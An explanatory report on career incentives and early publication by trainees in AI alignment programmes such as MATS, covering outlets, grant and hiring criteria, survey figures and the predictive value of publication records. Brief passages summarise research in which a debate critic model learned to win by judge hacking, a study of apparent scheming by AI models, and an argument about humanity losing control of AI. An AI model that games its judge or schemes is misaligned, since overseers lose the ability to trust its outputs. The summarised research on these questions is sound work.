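# Career incentives and early publication by trainees in AI alignment programmes

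## What are preliminary alignment posts, and who writes them?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many people enter the field through short training programmes that pair them with working researchers, and some put results online within weeks of starting a project. A *preliminary post* is a public write-up of results that the author regards as unfinished or has not yet fully checked.

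Other researchers read such posts for the findings, while funders and employers may read them for evidence of what the author can do. A *selector* is anyone who decides a newcomer's next step: a programme, mentor, funder, employer or PhD admissions committee. A *career signal* is something a person does that selectors read as evidence of ability they cannot see directly.

### The programmes

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) publishes more figures about itself than most programmes do. It has trained cohorts since the winter of 2021–22 and now works from Berkeley and London. According to its *Autumn 2026* programme page, the main phase is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research; the latest cohort finished on 4 December 2026. MATS calls its participants fellows and used to call them scholars, while some other programmes call theirs mentees. This report uses *trainee* for any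 participant in a time-limited alignment research programme.

A mentor is an established researcher who guides a trainee's project, often while working full-time at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. At MATS, the two meet for at least an hour a week and message each other in between. Some mentors assign the project and others offer a shortlist. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas at the start, and trainees get about a week to try them out before saying which they prefer. MATS also employs research managers, who help trainees plan the work and keep to deadlines.

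Trainees arrive with very different backgrounds. For its *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS surveyed its early alumni, and of the 72 who replied, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. Boyd Kane, who attended from January to March 2026, had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a highly rated conference. In *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice* (2026), Kane describes a weekly schedule centred on a Thursday progress meeting with two mentors. Kane's team spent about five of its twelve weeks looking for a good idea, while most teams, as far as Kane could tell, spent two weeks or less. In a ten-week programme, a team that spends two weeks finding an idea has about two months left to get a result.

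Halfway through, trainees write a research plan, and at the end they present their work at a symposium. Many then move into an *extension*, a further funded period that requires a separate application. At MATS, extensions last 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one.

Other programmes have different schedules. Fellows in Anthropic's programme work for four months, with the stated aim of producing something public, such as a paper. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is part-time and remote. Its spring 2026 round ran from mid-February to mid-May and offered more than 130 projects.

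### Where the work appears

A trainee with a result can choose among several outlets, which differ in how much checking happens before publication. Forum posts get the least. On LessWrong, a web forum that grew out of the rationalist community and where alignment researchers now gather, authors publish when they like and readers check the work afterwards in the comments. Its offshoot, the Alignment Forum, is more selective, though it vets people more than individual pieces. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, authors must first win "significant trust" from existing members.

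The next venue is arXiv, a public repository where researchers share papers before peer review. Its moderators screen submissions only lightly. Workshops, which are usually small meetings attached to a larger conference, do send papers to reviewers, but many welcome work in progress. Full papers at the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, go to several reviewers and have a high chance of rejection. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

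This ranking is only a rough guide to reliability. Overworked conference reviewers now use ChatGPT for some of their reading, a practice ICML has publicly condemned, and commenters can read a forum post more carefully than referees read a paper. The outlets also overlap. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page lists both free-standing research notes and short announcements that link to a finished arXiv paper, so a post is not necessarily preliminary because it appears on LessWrong.

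All of these, along with code releases, count as *legible output*, meaning work that an outsider can recognise and assess quickly. An outsider cannot easily see a month spent finding out that an idea does not work unless the trainee writes it up. A trainee's *public record* is all the posts, papers and code that a selector can find under the trainee's name.

### One post in detail

On 2 July 2026, a team from the winter 2026 MATS cohort posted an update on LessWrong about "debate", a proposed way of training AI systems to be honest. Two models argue over an answer, and training rewards the one that persuades a judge. Proponents hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

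In *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, Lennie Wells, Joan Velja and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics problems. One copy of a language model proposed a solution, another copy criticised it, and a smaller, weaker model judged. Over training, the proposed solutions became more accurate. They improved more than in a run without a critic, but less than in a run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers. The critic also learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emphatic language, and the judge increasingly sided with it.

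The authors acknowledged that their numbers were weak evidence. The plots came from a single random seed, which determines everything in training that depends on chance. They had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic, and they had not run all the controls they wanted. They estimated that one run cost about $250, so testing four set-ups three times each would cost roughly $3,000. They called the results "signs-of-life" and asked readers to suggest better datasets.

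The team published in July instead of waiting for more runs. They wrote that they had put the update first "for logistical reasons" but did not say what these were, so the post is no evidence of a career motive. The post was not careless either, since Velja and one of the two mentors reviewed the text and six other named people commented on a draft. It is still a career signal, whether or not anyone meant it as one, because a selector who came across it would learn that the team could get a difficult kind of training to run and could find the weak points in its own experiment.

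### When posts appear in a trainee's year

People first have reason to write these posts when they apply to a programme. SPAR's *Advice for applying* suggests that technical applicants do independent research, perhaps starting by replicating a published paper, and that policy applicants gather writing samples or start a blog. These posts are often an author's first. Selectors also consider other evidence. MATS, for example, asks for references and uses *work tests*, tasks that a selector sets and marks, including a coding assessment of three to five hours.

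The next chance to post comes mid-project, when a trainee has a direction and can still change it. On 29 July 2025, LessWrong user GideonF posted an argument that humanity could permanently lose control even if it could shut its AIs down, with the label "MATS project summary for feedback" in the title. MATS's *Summer 2025* page dates the summer cohort's symposium to 22 August, more than three weeks later, so comments could still change the final version.

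A third cluster of posts appears around the end of the main phase. All 87 MATS trainees from winter 2026 contributed to the poster session at the programme's symposium on 28 March. Two of the projects shown there had appeared on LessWrong in the previous ten days. One, posted on 18 March, attributed some apparent scheming by AI models to a wish to please the researchers. The other, posted on 24 March, dealt with agents that cannot trust their future selves.

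MATS extensions begin about two weeks after the main phase ends, so the decision on who gets one falls close to the final weeks. A trainee who submitted a paper to a conference on the first day of the programme would barely have heard back by the last day. By then, a forum post or an arXiv paper is about the most a trainee can have made public from work done during the main phase.

Trainees can aim for slower outlets during the extension. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 trainees in an extension that then lasted four months. Almost all had stayed on because they felt that after ten weeks they had only just gained momentum and were still far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work. Trainees planned around the deadlines for NeurIPS and an ICML workshop, which fell in late May, about eight weeks into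 the extension.

About 75% of the cohort published in some form. MATS reports the peer-reviewed share inconsistently, as 57% of the whole cohort in one place and as 57% of those who published (about 43% of the cohort) in another.

Many trainees also look for work during the extension. Kane advises against applying for jobs during the main phase and calls the extension "the perfect time to look for a job", adding that MATS encourages this. Trainees therefore tend to write up their research and look for jobs in the same months.

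### How many publish

The most frequently cited figures come from a dated 2024 survey, answered by 72 MATS alumni, or 46% of everyone who took part in the first four cohorts. The last of those cohorts was in summer 2023, and MATS has run seven more since. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme. The most common form was a LessWrong post, at 45%. Asked about the programme's effect, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months according to 10%, and by one to six months according to 14%. Only 8% said it had made the quality "much higher".

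These are people's guesses about what would have happened if they had not attended, and "possibly" is an easy answer to choose. MATS also did not report which posts their authors considered finished, so the 45% doesn't show how many were preliminary.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has similar totals. MATS could match 106 respondents to cohorts from summer 2023 onwards, and its cohort figures add up to 68 people (64%) with at least one publication. In the most recent cohort, whose main phase had ended only in August, 12 of the 33 respondents already reported a publication. Some of that work probably came from other projects, since six of the 33 reported a paper at a top conference, and a paper begun in June would be unlikely to have passed review by then. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were the most likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound.

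Trainees' output has kept growing. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 cohort, it credited its 446 past trainees with more than 150 papers. By December 2026, it reported over 215 research publications in four years on its website. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellows programme since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it.

### How many compete for a place

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down the selection process. A language model first screened out about a tenth of the applications. The rest were scored against set criteria, also by a language model, which cut the field to 804. Mentors reviewed applications only after that. They ranked 189 people as candidates they might take, and a third of those were put on the waiting list.

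Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold over three years. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications not quite doubled in two years, from 1,184 for summer 2024 to 2,210 (including seven duplicates) for summer 2026, with 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the cohorts in between. Either most of the twentyfold rise came earlier, from a very small base, or the two sources count different things.

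SPAR is easier to get into, partly because applicants can try for many projects at once. In autumn 2025, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Competition for particular mentors varied widely, with the most popular project drawing 249 applications and the least popular drawing five.

All these publication figures cover only people who were admitted. More than 2,000 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 received no offer, and no programme's statistics include anything they posted to strengthen their applications.

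## What do funders, employers and PhD programmes look for?

Selectors want different kinds of evidence. Employers put most trust in a reference from someone they know who has worked with the applicant. Grantmakers like a track record, which they describe mainly as papers. A forum post seems to help most when the applicant has neither a trusted referee nor a paper. Most of this comes from selectors' accounts of how they choose, which may differ from what they do when they have several hundred applications to review.

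### Programmes and their extensions

A newcomer can get into a programme without a public record. MATS uses work tests and, depending on the mentor, may also ask for an interview or a writing sample. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, works at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). Many of Nanda's applicants are new to the subject and spend a weekend on a small project for the application. Nanda can judge this work even if it is never made public.

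Even so, programmes encourage people to post their work. In 2026 one applicant collected rejection letters from about 20 AI safety organisations. One of the most common suggestions in them was to do some work in public, for example on LessWrong or GitHub.

MATS chose participants for its extension, which ran from April to July 2024, based on their mentor's endorsement, a research plan and proof of outside funding. Alumni and contractors assessed the plans. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for work on catastrophic risks, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving. The main cohort had 63 trainees. Fifty people applied for the extension, and MATS accepted 36 of them (72%).

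The extension before it worked in nearly the same way. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report in MATS's retrospective on its summer 2023 programme that 25 of 33 applicants got in. MATS valued an outside grant because it gave an independent view of the trainee's research. In the research plan, trainees had to identify a danger from AI, explain how their work would reduce it and set out a project. They averaged 74 marks out of 100 and tended to lose the most on identifying the danger and explaining how their work would reduce it. A grader could award full marks without seeing a finished result.

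None of these conditions requires a public post, and about 80% of recent applicants for the extension were accepted. In summer 2023, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of trainees, though not every mentor answered. Trainees therefore have little reason to rush out a LessWrong post to get the extension. However, the acceptance rate excludes those who never applied (27 of the 60 trainees in summer 2023), some of whom may have held back because their results looked weak.

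Any pressure from the extension itself probably comes through the mentor. Rocket and colleagues warn that trainees may hide problems from a mentor who has a say in whether they stay. MATS therefore kept its coaches separate from its evaluators in summer 2023. From the next cohort on, research managers replaced those coaches and sent mentors structured reports. A trainee in that position has good reason to show steady progress each week, which could encourage hasty conclusions, though the trainee would be presenting them to one person in a private meeting.

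About three quarters of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension published something. MATS reports the peer-reviewed share in two conflicting ways, so the number with a peer-reviewed paper could be about 20 or about 15.

The career figures cover only part of the group. MATS got 16 replies to a survey near the end of the extension, mostly from trainees in London, and 18 to a follow-up about five months later. In the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, which would be 11 of the 18. A third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes and three people had no job. MATS reported 6% at technical safety organisations in one passage and about 17% at "established orgs" in another, so between one and three people had the kind of job that most of the cohort wanted.

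Almost all the trainees in the first survey had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier laboratory (a leading AI developer) and then did so. One person took a technical job at such a company, but not in safety. Another was hired by a safety organisation and thought it "probably only happened because of MATS". Publishing was common in this group but few got the most popular jobs, so a publication can't have been enough by itself to get one.

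When asked what they would tell their successors, some former trainees suggested publishing and building a good reputation to help with future opportunities. MATS also concluded that it should keep encouraging publications and "legible outputs". So trainees hear from both their predecessors and their programme that visible work helps a career, even though the extension does not formally require any.

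### Grants

The outside funding was harder to get than the place. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded 263 of the 878 applications it received in the year to March 2023, or 30%, according to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Those applications ranged from biosecurity to translation, so trainees may have had a higher success rate than the average applicant.

One fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could then add their own scores. The fund made a grant if the average cleared a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022 and then 2.5. By August 2023 it had reached 2.9 because donations had fallen while applications grew in number and quality.

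Linch Zhang, a fund manager, described the kind of application that scored close to the funding threshold. A recent graduate, perhaps mentored by a fairly prominent safety researcher, asks for 6 to 12 months' pay to work on a project. The mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. Zhang would think more highly of an applicant who had "a more substantial track record" or showed further signs of dedication or exceptional talent. Zhang estimated that the median application of this kind would have scored slightly below the 2.5 threshold and well below 2.9.

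This roughly describes a MATS trainee applying for extension funding. An endorsement that strongly influenced MATS might not persuade the fund, so an extra piece of public work could decide the outcome. Zhang did not say whether a forum post would count.

The timing of applications made it harder for trainees to show finished work. Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the median wait for a decision was about a month and the average was two months. In summer 2023, trainees began research on 10 July and the extension started on 18 September. To have an answer by then, a trainee had to apply by about 18 August if the wait was the median, less than six weeks into the research, and about a week into it if the wait was two months.

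Many trainees reused parts of their research plan in their applications, as MATS had intended. They could also offer their mentor's support, any work from before the programme and perhaps a preliminary post. The fund attributed its cash shortage partly to the number of applications from MATS trainees, but rated those applications as better than usual.

It is unclear how the Long-Term Future Fund treated applicants' forum posts. In the fund's *May 2021* grant write-ups, managers cited an applicant's Alignment Forum posts as evidence in the applicant's favour. But a commenter in a 2019 thread, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, wrote that most of the independent researchers the fund supported had little or no online presence.

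The same thread suggests that a public record could matter even to grantmakers who know an applicant well. Managers and applicants often know each other in this small field. If one manager thought that a colleague had a strong conflict of interest over an applicant, the fund would want independent evidence before making a grant, and published work can provide it.

By late 2024, applicants near the funding threshold looked more academic. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) describes nine lightly fictionalised applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Four are for technical research on AI, and the applicants in all four have published in machine-learning venues, other peer-reviewed venues or journals. None of the nine descriptions mentions a forum post. Each is only a few sentences long, so it includes what the fund's staff thought worth mentioning,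 not everything they considered. Still, if applicants with published papers were borderline, one preliminary post would probably not have been enough to get a weaker applicant funded.

Grantmakers also have trouble judging the research directly. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout notes (2024) discuss independent work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out the concepts a model uses, and similar work that Anthropic released at about the same time. A senior researcher objected that the Anthropic work was far more valuable. The grantmaker found the argument plausible but admitted to lacking the technical expertise to settle it. A grantmaker in that position has to rely on other people's opinions or on where the work appeared.

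For its *Career development and transition funding*, Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought hard about catastrophic risk or the long-term future, have relevant abilities and can explain their career plans in reasonable detail. Publications are not among these criteria, though applicants can include them on their CV. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, academic transcripts and a CV of up to two pages. Coefficient Giving accepts applications all year and aims to review them within six weeks.

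The scheme pays for graduate study and career changes, so many applicants are just starting out. Alexandra Souly, a grantee profiled by Coefficient Giving, was a software engineer at Microsoft when awarded the grant, and all the research papers mentioned in the profile came later. Funders naturally profile their successes, but Souly's case shows that a research record is not required.

Some of the LTFF's managers also make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. According to the fund's *Our grantmaking process*, they favour people with a record of valuable work, particularly in the area of the application, but are "very open" to applicants with no experience in AI safety who show other signs of promise.

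FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is stricter about references. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, because it has too few people to evaluate open applications. Publishing posts therefore can't directly get a researcher considered, though an expert could first hear of someone through a post.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is no longer an option. Its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they were stepping back. EA Funds, the organisation behind the LTFF, launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to replace it, with a new full-time team. Individuals can apply at any time, and grants will typically be below $150,000. The team expects most grants to achieve little and is looking for the occasional great success, which ought to suit applicants without much of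 a record. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, the first by the end of 2026.

MATS also now describes its extension as funded and open to trainees who show "strong research potential" in the main phase, and doesn't mention an outside grant. If trainees no longer need one, grantmakers have less influence over them than in 2023 and 2024. Grantmakers would matter mostly to people who want to work independently afterwards, as a third of those in the spring 2024 follow-up did.

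### Jobs

By the time trainees look for jobs, usually during the extension, a mentor has watched them work for months. Employers seem to care about that more than any publication. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for its 2026 report on the talent the field needs. According to the report, the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them directly or hearing from a trusted colleague who has, and either is worth far more than credentials, interviews "or even publications".

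Organisations look for people who will need little help because senior researchers are scarce and each can supervise only a few juniors. A bad hire uses up time that those researchers cannot spare. Some interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. A forum post from the same fellowship is even weaker evidence of independence, especially when it carries a mentor's name. Several organisations wanted longer or more structured ways to observe candidates, and some suggested four-week work trials.

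This evidence has limits. John Teichman of MATS conducted every interview and wrote up the general impression, without counting how many people held each view. The conclusion also suits MATS, since a fellowship with a well-known mentor is a good way to get the kind of reference employers say they want.

MATS was more willing to count papers in the 2024 version of its report. It argued that if two postdocs had spent the same time in academia, the one with substantially more papers of similar quality was the better "Iterator", its term for a researcher who gets through experiments quickly. A reader objected that paper counts are easy to game and that good projects sometimes produce no paper. MATS largely agreed, and added that it did not want to rely too heavily on publication counts when selecting trainees.

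Nanda at first seems to disagree with the employers. In a guide for newcomers to interpretability, last updated in September 2025, he calls public research output "your best credential" for getting a job, a PhD place or a mentor. It proves that a person can do research and find something interesting. It also lets an unknown researcher compete with someone from a famous university, because readers can judge the work for themselves.

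The guide then describes hiring from the manager's side. Managers take a risk when they hire, because they have very little information and every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit. They therefore want evidence that is hard to fake. A history of finished projects is better evidence that someone is productive and conscientious than an interview, which reveals little about either trait. If the record is good enough, Nanda writes, the interview may only need to check for warning signs and confirm that the candidate can code and run experiments.

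Nanda thinks referees exaggerate so much, especially in the United States, that a manager learns almost nothing from a reference unless they know the referee or understand the culture the referee comes from. Mentors at programmes like MATS are an exception because they often know the people doing the hiring.

Nanda and the employers disagree less than it first appears, because Nanda was writing for people trying to enter the field, many of whom have no mentor. Those without one cannot offer a trusted reference, and they use public work to get noticed by someone who might later write one. Trainees already have a mentor. A post can still get them noticed by employers their mentor does not know, but it probably helps them less than it would help an outsider. If that is right, the career case for posting is strongest before a programme and weakens during it. This inference rests on two sources,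 both with ties to MATS, and nobody has tested it on hiring data.

Nanda also ranks the kinds of public output. A blog post is fine for a beginner. An arXiv paper is "much more legible" and takes little extra effort if the post is already good, although a first-time author needs an endorsement from someone with several arXiv papers. A conference paper takes much more work and acceptance depends partly on luck, but it is useful to people who need credentials. Nanda adds that interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do.

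None of this is advice to publish quickly. Nanda tells beginners to spend up to a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects, without worrying about public output, before they start serious write-ups. Nanda claims to think well of people who release careful negative results and poorly of those who exaggerate their results. Overselling a preliminary finding would therefore hurt a trainee's chances of being selected by Nanda, if Nanda noticed.

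Some jobs require skills that a research post can hardly show. Leading AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. They mostly fill the second kind of job by promoting from within, because it requires years of software experience and familiarity with the company's own systems. Nanda likewise warns that independent research does not prepare people for most industry laboratories, where they would share a large and complex codebase with hundreds of colleagues. Such an employer would learn more from a coding test or a period of working together than from a paper, let alone a post.

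### PhD places

The evidence on PhD admissions is mostly second-hand. Nanda says that public output helps people win PhD places, among other things, but this is the opinion of an industry mentor who has no PhD and thinks doing one is often a bad idea. Academic supervisors have a reason to want students who publish, since a student's papers also help the supervisor's reputation. An admissions committee might reasonably see a paper written before the PhD as a good sign, and a preprint as a weaker one.

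The results of the spring 2024 extension are consistent with this. Four of the 18 people in the follow-up were in PhD programmes, and MATS thought academia had been easier to get into than the frontier laboratories in at least some cases. Two trainees had made academia their first choice and got it. The figures include people returning to a PhD they had already started, so they are weak evidence about admissions.

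Application deadlines may matter more than admissions committees' preferences. Many American PhD programmes take applications once a year, around December, and decide over the winter. The MATS cohort that finished on 4 December 2026 ended just as many of those applications were due. Trainees in it who wanted to show committees this autumn's research needed a preprint or a post by then. Trainees in the winter 2026 cohort, which finished in March, had more than eight months to turn the same kind of project into a paper.

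A forum post may also count for less outside the field. Alignment mentors know LessWrong and can tell a careful research note from a weak one. A machine-learning professor may know neither the site nor the people commenting on it, and would find an arXiv paper in a familiar format easier to judge. A preprint and a letter from a mentor the department has heard of are therefore probably worth more to a PhD applicant than a forum post, though this is again an inference from the selector's position rather than from admissions records.

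### What trainees think they lack

Many trainees worry about their publication record. Rocket and colleagues asked the summer 2023 cohort, at the start and end of the eight-week research phase, what obstacles they faced to a successful career in alignment research. By the end, 75% named their publication record, more than at the start, and it had become the most common obstacle. Software engineering experience was the only other obstacle to become more common, while most others became less common.

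MATS suggested that trainees who came to see their publication record as an obstacle may have learned that they had underestimated it, turned to it after dealing with other obstacles, or switched to careers where publications count for more. Trainees who stopped seeing their record as an obstacle tended to credit their mentors with a larger share of the programme's value. MATS took this as a sign that mentors were especially useful to people who managed to publish.

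The survey measured what trainees believed about selectors, who may care less about publications than trainees suppose. But these beliefs matter more to a trainee's decision to post a paper than selectors' actual preferences do. A trainee who thinks a thin publication record is their main obstacle has a reason to publish soon, even if an employer would rather call their mentor.

At the end of the spring 2024 extension, at least 60% of the 16 trainees who replied were unsure whether they had the skills and experience for technical jobs, and their concerns included needing research experience "for credibility". This is the nearest later figure, but MATS did not report publication record separately that time, so the two surveys can't show whether worry about it has grown or shrunk since 2023.

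## How well does a public record predict good research?

Trainees worry about their publication records, and many selectors read them. Whether selectors should rely on them depends on whether people with stronger records go on to do better research. The most direct data on alignment trainees come from one analysis of uncertain origin, which suggests that people who have published are likely to publish again but doesn't measure the quality of their work. Studies of PhD students have much the same limitation, and none of this research tests forum posts separately.

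### Where the MATS data come from

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unsigned set of 31 short analyses of MATS's admissions data, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted on a website separate from MATS's own. The method notes to *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention an instructions file for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI model probably did some of the work. MATS does not appear to have acknowledged the analyses publicly, and its admissions page does not mention them. The stage-by-stage figures for summer 2026 applicants, given earlier, come from the same website, so the same doubts apply.

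The data are probably real. They include mentors' private ratings, and the number of trainees for winter 2026 is right. The admissions process also matches the descriptions on MATS's website and in *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, written by someone who got into the autumn 2026 cohort.

The written summaries are less reliable than the tables, which they sometimes contradict. For one regression, the table lists 57, 67 and 55 trainees in three cohorts, while the summary in *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery* gives 37, 58 and 55. The author also describes mentors' ratings as roughly flat from one cohort to the next. But someone speaking for MATS wrote in the online comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that measures of trainees' technical ability, including those ratings, had "consistently increased". The comment may cover a longer period. The tables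 are the safer source, though they are also unconfirmed.

### Mentors' ratings

MATS mentors rate trainees on their skill in the subject, how well they carry out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to the mission. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well information from trainees' applications predicted the average of these ratings. R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for, was 0.08 for the winter 2024–25 cohort, 0.34 for summer 2025 and 0.26 for winter 2026. The author's summary gives it as below 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for the last two.

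Even the correct figures are probably too high. Adding a predictor to this kind of model almost always raises R², even if the predictor is random noise. The first model seems to have had five predictors, including a coding-test score and level of education. With 57 people, five columns of random numbers would produce an R² of about 0.09 on average, slightly more than the actual predictors did. The two later models seem to have had nine predictors. The standard correction for the number of predictors lowers their R² values from 0.34 to about 0.23 and from 0.26 to about 0.12.

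The four extra predictors were reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical skill and motivation to work on AI safety. They may explain why the later models did better, but it is hard to tell how much the publication score contributed. According to the Part C summary, the publication score predicted mentors' ratings. In the regression write-up, however, the author mentions research independence as a promising predictor and concludes that no feature was consistently strong.

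Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of research quality. A single factor accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation across the four ratings. The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which mentors who think well of a trainee overall tend to give high marks for everything. Reviewers' grades for trainees' research plans, another possible measure, correlated only weakly with the ratings. A mentor may also think more highly of a trainee for having published, and then the rating isn't an independent check on the publication.

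### Later publications

The author also examined which trainees went on to publish, using a tracker of alumni papers, and *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports the results as AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trainee who published than to a randomly chosen trainee who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four cohorts, the AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.78. In summer 2025 and winter 2026, the reviewers' score for publication record was the strongest single predictor.

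These results are in-sample, meaning the author tested each model on the same people used to build it. The groups had between 21 and 87 people, and a model built on a small group can fit that group's quirks and then do worse on anyone new. The author expects lower AUCs for new trainees. The confidence intervals were also wide, with lower ends between 0.54 and 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

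Even if publishing before the programme predicts publishing after it, this does not show that publishing is a sign of good research. A trainee who writes up every experiment within a fortnight will probably have more publications, both before and after the programme, than one who repeats each experiment several times first. A model could predict this difference correctly without indicating which trainee does better research.

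The winter 2026 result may mostly reflect how quickly trainees publish. That cohort started in January and the analysis is dated 10 May, so the 13 of 87 trainees counted as published in the model had published within about four months of starting. Some had probably begun the work before the programme. A strong record therefore helped to identify people who publish quickly, which does not address the worry that trainees publish too quickly. The tracker also included citation counts, a rough measure of influence, but the author did not report whether applicants' records predicted them.

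Research on established academics is mixed on whether prolific authors do better work. *All downhill from the PhD?* (2020) describes a study of 48,000 Swedish researchers in which each paper by a more prolific author had a better chance of being highly cited. *Can the Journal Impact Factor Be Used as a Criterion* (2017) cites a similar result for 26,000 researchers at Italian universities. But Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro found in *Association between productivity and journal impact across disciplines and career age* (2021) that leading Brazilian scientists who published more tended to publish in less prestigious journals, though the strength of this pattern varied by discipline.

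Citations partly follow reputation, which makes the Swedish and Italian results harder to interpret. Well-known researchers get more recognition than lesser-known ones for the same work, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. A researcher could become well known by publishing a lot and then collect more citations per paper without the papers getting any better.

### When a useful signal looks useless

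The MATS analysis can also make a record look less informative than it is. Mentors can rate only the people MATS admitted, who had already done well on whatever MATS selected for. Statisticians call this range restriction. A trait used to select people predicts much less among those admitted than among all applicants.

Suppose ten people apply to a programme. It scores each public record from 1 to 10, and their later research turns out as follows.

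| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later research | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten, the correlation between the two scores is 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If the programme admits only the four with the best records (G, H, I and J), the correlation within that group is exactly 0. Someone who studied only the admitted group would conclude that records were useless, even though selecting by record had picked out the four best researchers.

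For summer 2026, MATS combined its scores for applicants' research, technical and soft skills into one number. The combined score's AUC for predicting whether any mentor would want an applicant was 0.82 across the whole pool, but only 0.68 among applicants who had already reached the mentors.

Range restriction may also explain the "CodeSignal paradox". *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores on a coding test predicted who got into MATS, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings of those admitted, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. It recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight, without considering range restriction. However, *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, by the same author, attributes another near-zero correlation to "severe range restriction".

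Selection can distort the comparison in a second way. An applicant who got in despite a poor coding score probably had some other strength, such as unusually good research ideas. So admitted trainees with low scores may do as well as those with high ones, even if coding skill matters. The same goes for publications, since a trainee admitted without any must have impressed MATS in some other way.

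We would expect weak results among admitted trainees if the publication record were useless, but also if it were useful and MATS had already used it to select them. This problem could be serious at MATS because it accepts so few applicants. None of this means that the test or the publication record works.

Range restriction should be less of a problem in a less selective programme. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* concerns a fellowship run by a student group in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers interviewed 37 and 40 people in two rounds for about 15 places each, but in the spring rounds they interviewed 22 and admitted most of them. When they raised this in the comments, a reader replied that the applicants might all have been strong because weaker candidates had never applied, which would restrict the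 range before the organisers made any decision.

### PhD students

PhD programmes have tracked more people for longer, but the two most relevant studies also cover only admitted students. Neither tested whether publications from before admission predict anything.

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) followed 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. It counted the papers on which each student was first author, which in this field usually means having done most of the work. The students had an average of 18 months' research experience when they applied, and those with more experience did not go on to publish more. Scores from half-hour interviews with faculty did not predict publications either.

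Referees were better at predicting which students would publish. Each student's three referees rated them from "exceptional" to "below average". Students with the best average ratings later averaged 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.15 for students in the two lowest groups. Hall and colleagues suggest that this is because referees had watched the students do research over time, while interviewers had only 30 minutes. This supports the alignment employers who trust a colleague's word over a publication. But the study measured success by counting papers, so it doesn't show whether referees can identify careful researchers as well as productive ones.

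The MATS data offer only a weak comparison. In *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, winter 2026 trainees with a referee from an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings from mentors, averaging 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31. Knowing where the referees worked did not improve predictions based on reviewers' scores. The analysis did not cover what the referees wrote, which may matter more.

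*Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) studied American programmes that train doctors to do research, using survey data on 4,659 graduates and fuller records for 593 students at two medical schools. Grades, admission-test scores and time between college and the programme did not predict how well students did or whether they later worked in research. For 255 graduates with complete records of their PhD papers, adding the number of papers and the prestige of the journals did not improve predictions of who ended up in a research-oriented workplace. The sample may have been too small to detect a link, and a person's workplace is a poor measure of the quality of their research.

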